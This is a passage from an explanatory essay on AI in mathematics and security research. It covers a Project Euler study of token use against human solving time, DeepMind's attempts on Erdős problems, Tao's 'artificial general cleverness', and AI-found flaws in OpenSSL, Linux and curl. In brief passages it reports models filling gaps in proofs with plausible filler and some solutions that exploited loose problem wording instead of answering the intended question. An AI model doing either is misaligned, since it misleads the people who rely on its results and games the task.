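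The pattern may also arise partly because counterexamples are easier to verify than long proofs. Anyone can check the three points above with a pencil, so the news could spread within a day, while a long proof may take experts months to trust. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune in July that models tended to bridge gaps in such proofs with plausible filler. A model could therefore be equally good at both kinds of problem and still be credited with more counterexamples.

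Some counterexamples are hard to verify as well. The essay *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* discusses the unit distance result alongside class field theory, a part of number theory that still has no short proofs. In 2025, its author thought formalising the general theory was a fantasy. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of the counterexample.

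### Does difficulty slow machines down more than people?

According to Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Gowers made a testable prediction at a workshop in September 2025. He proposed that as proofs get longer, the time current AI methods need to find them grows much faster than the time a trained mathematician needs. If so, a machine could be much faster on short proofs and still be slower on long ones.

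Suppose every step of a proof offers ten choices. A person using judgement has to search only one step in five, while a machine has to search three in ten. For a proof of 20 steps, the person faces 10⁴ possibilities and the machine 10⁶. For 100 steps, the figures are 10²⁰ and 10³⁰. A machine that examined possibilities a million times faster than the person would finish first on proofs shorter than 60 steps, but would be increasingly slower than the person on longer ones.

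Holmes and Schmitt expressed the relation as

machine effort = a × (human time)^b

In the example, b is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. If Gowers's hypothesis is right, b should be greater than 1. The researchers tested this on 50 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some programming. They used 3,840 attempts by 26 combinations of model and settings, and could fit the formula for 25 of the combinations. They measured human time as the average time of the five fastest correct solutions to each problem. They measured machine effort as the total number of tokens a model wrote on a problem, including in failed attempts, divided by its number of successes.

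The exponent relating a model's token use to the time people need was below 1 for 20 of the 25 models. It was 0.64 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an exponent of 0.64, the model uses 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. All five exceptions were models working inside a larger program that broke problems down or retried them, and for four of these the plausible range for the exponent included 1.

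On these problems, machines handled difficulty better than people did, the opposite of what Gowers had predicted. But solving the problems took programming as well as finding an idea. A person might think for half an hour and then spend two hours writing and debugging a program, while a model writes the program in minutes. Models could also run up to 200 pieces of code per attempt. The token count leaves out the computation those programs did, so a model that used a brute-force program instead of an insight would have looked efficient.

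Models may also write too much on easy problems. If two problems need 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the model adds 10,000 tokens of needless checking to each, the totals are 11,000 and 110,000. The second problem then seems to need ten times as many tokens as the first instead of 100 times, which would reduce an exponent of 1 to 0.5. The human times are uncertain too, because the website measures them from publication and some solvers may have used AI.

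The most serious limitation is that each model's fit included only problems that the model solved in at least half of its attempts. Holmes and Schmitt tried other thresholds, and the exponents for the three strongest models stayed below 1. But no threshold can include a problem that a model never solves, because that problem has no cost per success.

The study's other results suggest that those missing problems matter. GPT-5.4's chance of success halved with roughly every additional four hours that the fastest people needed. If this continued, a four-hour problem would take two attempts on average and a 40-hour problem about 1,000. Unless attempts on harder problems were shorter, the cost per solution would rise at least 500-fold, far more than the 4.4-fold rise the exponent implies. This is an extrapolation, because only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the point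 at which the models' success rate falls to 50 percent. Gowers could still be right about problems harder than the study could measure. The models tested are also older than Fable, and the paper came out a month before the Jacobian result.

### How many attempts failed?

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a method works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes OpenAI's claim that each of its ten results cost less than $2,000 at the prices it charges for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is very cheap for problems whose main result had not changed for at least a decade. But if the model had also failed on 90 other problems at the same cost per problem, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, counting the failures.

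In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a system based on their Gemini models on 700 problems that a database of Erdős's questions listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the proposed solutions and found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five apparently new solutions, or one for every 140 problems. Newer models would probably do better.

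A proof assistant would catch most of the failures. The exceptions were 50 correct solutions that missed the point of the problem by exploiting its loose wording, so people still had to read them.

People often have to contribute very little else. *Brute intelligence* describes how Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, disproved another conjecture with ChatGPT. His first message was "You should do a breakthrough", and the three that followed all told the model to keep going until it had a complete counterexample. Only one of those mentioned strategy, and it just asked for a clear one, so the model had to choose what to try without help. The essay compares this way of working to a million scientists in a million labs attempting the same problem.

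Tao had suggested the name "artificial general cleverness" for this kind of ability in December 2025. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which could include chance and brute-force computation and could be unreliable. He thought this was becoming real, but doubted that current tools were close to genuine general intelligence. He compared such cleverness to a magic trick, which is less impressive to people who know how it works. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, but he thought a machine could have one without the other.

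Tao's description fits the expert reactions that Gowers reported. But Tao didn't specify which problems cleverness can't solve, and he wrote it before the results of 2026. The Jacobian counterexample seemed like a miracle to him even after he had checked it.

Unverified claims add to the impression that AI succeeds at everything. In December 2026, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* quoted someone who believed they had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Such a claim is not evidence of a proof until experts or a proof assistant have checked the argument.

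### Old flaws in software

Thoroughness matters more in searching for security flaws. A program has a limited number of lines, so a machine can read all of them, including code that people stopped checking years ago because it seemed to work.

In January 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, released fixes for 12 security flaws, all of which the company AISLE had found with an AI system. Three had been in the code for about 25 years. People had audited the code many times, and automated tools had tested it with large numbers of inputs for years. The flaws were visible in the code, so people missed them partly because they hadn't read it closely enough.

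Even so, reading every line of a program doesn't cover everything the program can do. A 100-bit input has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and many flaws appear only when several parts of a program interact in an unusual order. A model has to guess which interactions are worth following, and its guesses vary between runs. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan asked OpenAI's o3 to review part of the Linux kernel that contained a flaw he knew about. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, someone would need 28 runs for a 90 percent chance of finding it. When he gave the model much more code at once, it found the same flaw in only one of 100 runs, but it also found a previously unknown one.

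A more intensive search can also involve telling the model what to ignore. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using its Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography. In the prompts, the researchers told the model they weren't looking for "low hanging fruit".

A wide search also produces false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw. A reviewer that catches 80 percent of the flaws and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound functions will report 8 real flaws and about 100 false ones. Repeating the review may catch the last two flaws, but it may also add false alarms. For some flaws, the model can confirm its report by writing a test that makes the program crash. Without such a test, a person has to investigate each report.

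AI tools have produced both false reports and useful ones for curl, a data-transfer tool whose development Daniel Stenberg leads. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, and more than 15 percent of the reports were once genuine. In 2025, the share fell below 5 percent as people sent in convincing AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 because the reports were exhausting the few volunteers who had to read them. But in autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers had used newer AI tools to send him lists of possible faults, which led to about 50 corrections. Most were for ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, but the bugs were real and were in code that people had been reading for more than 20 years.
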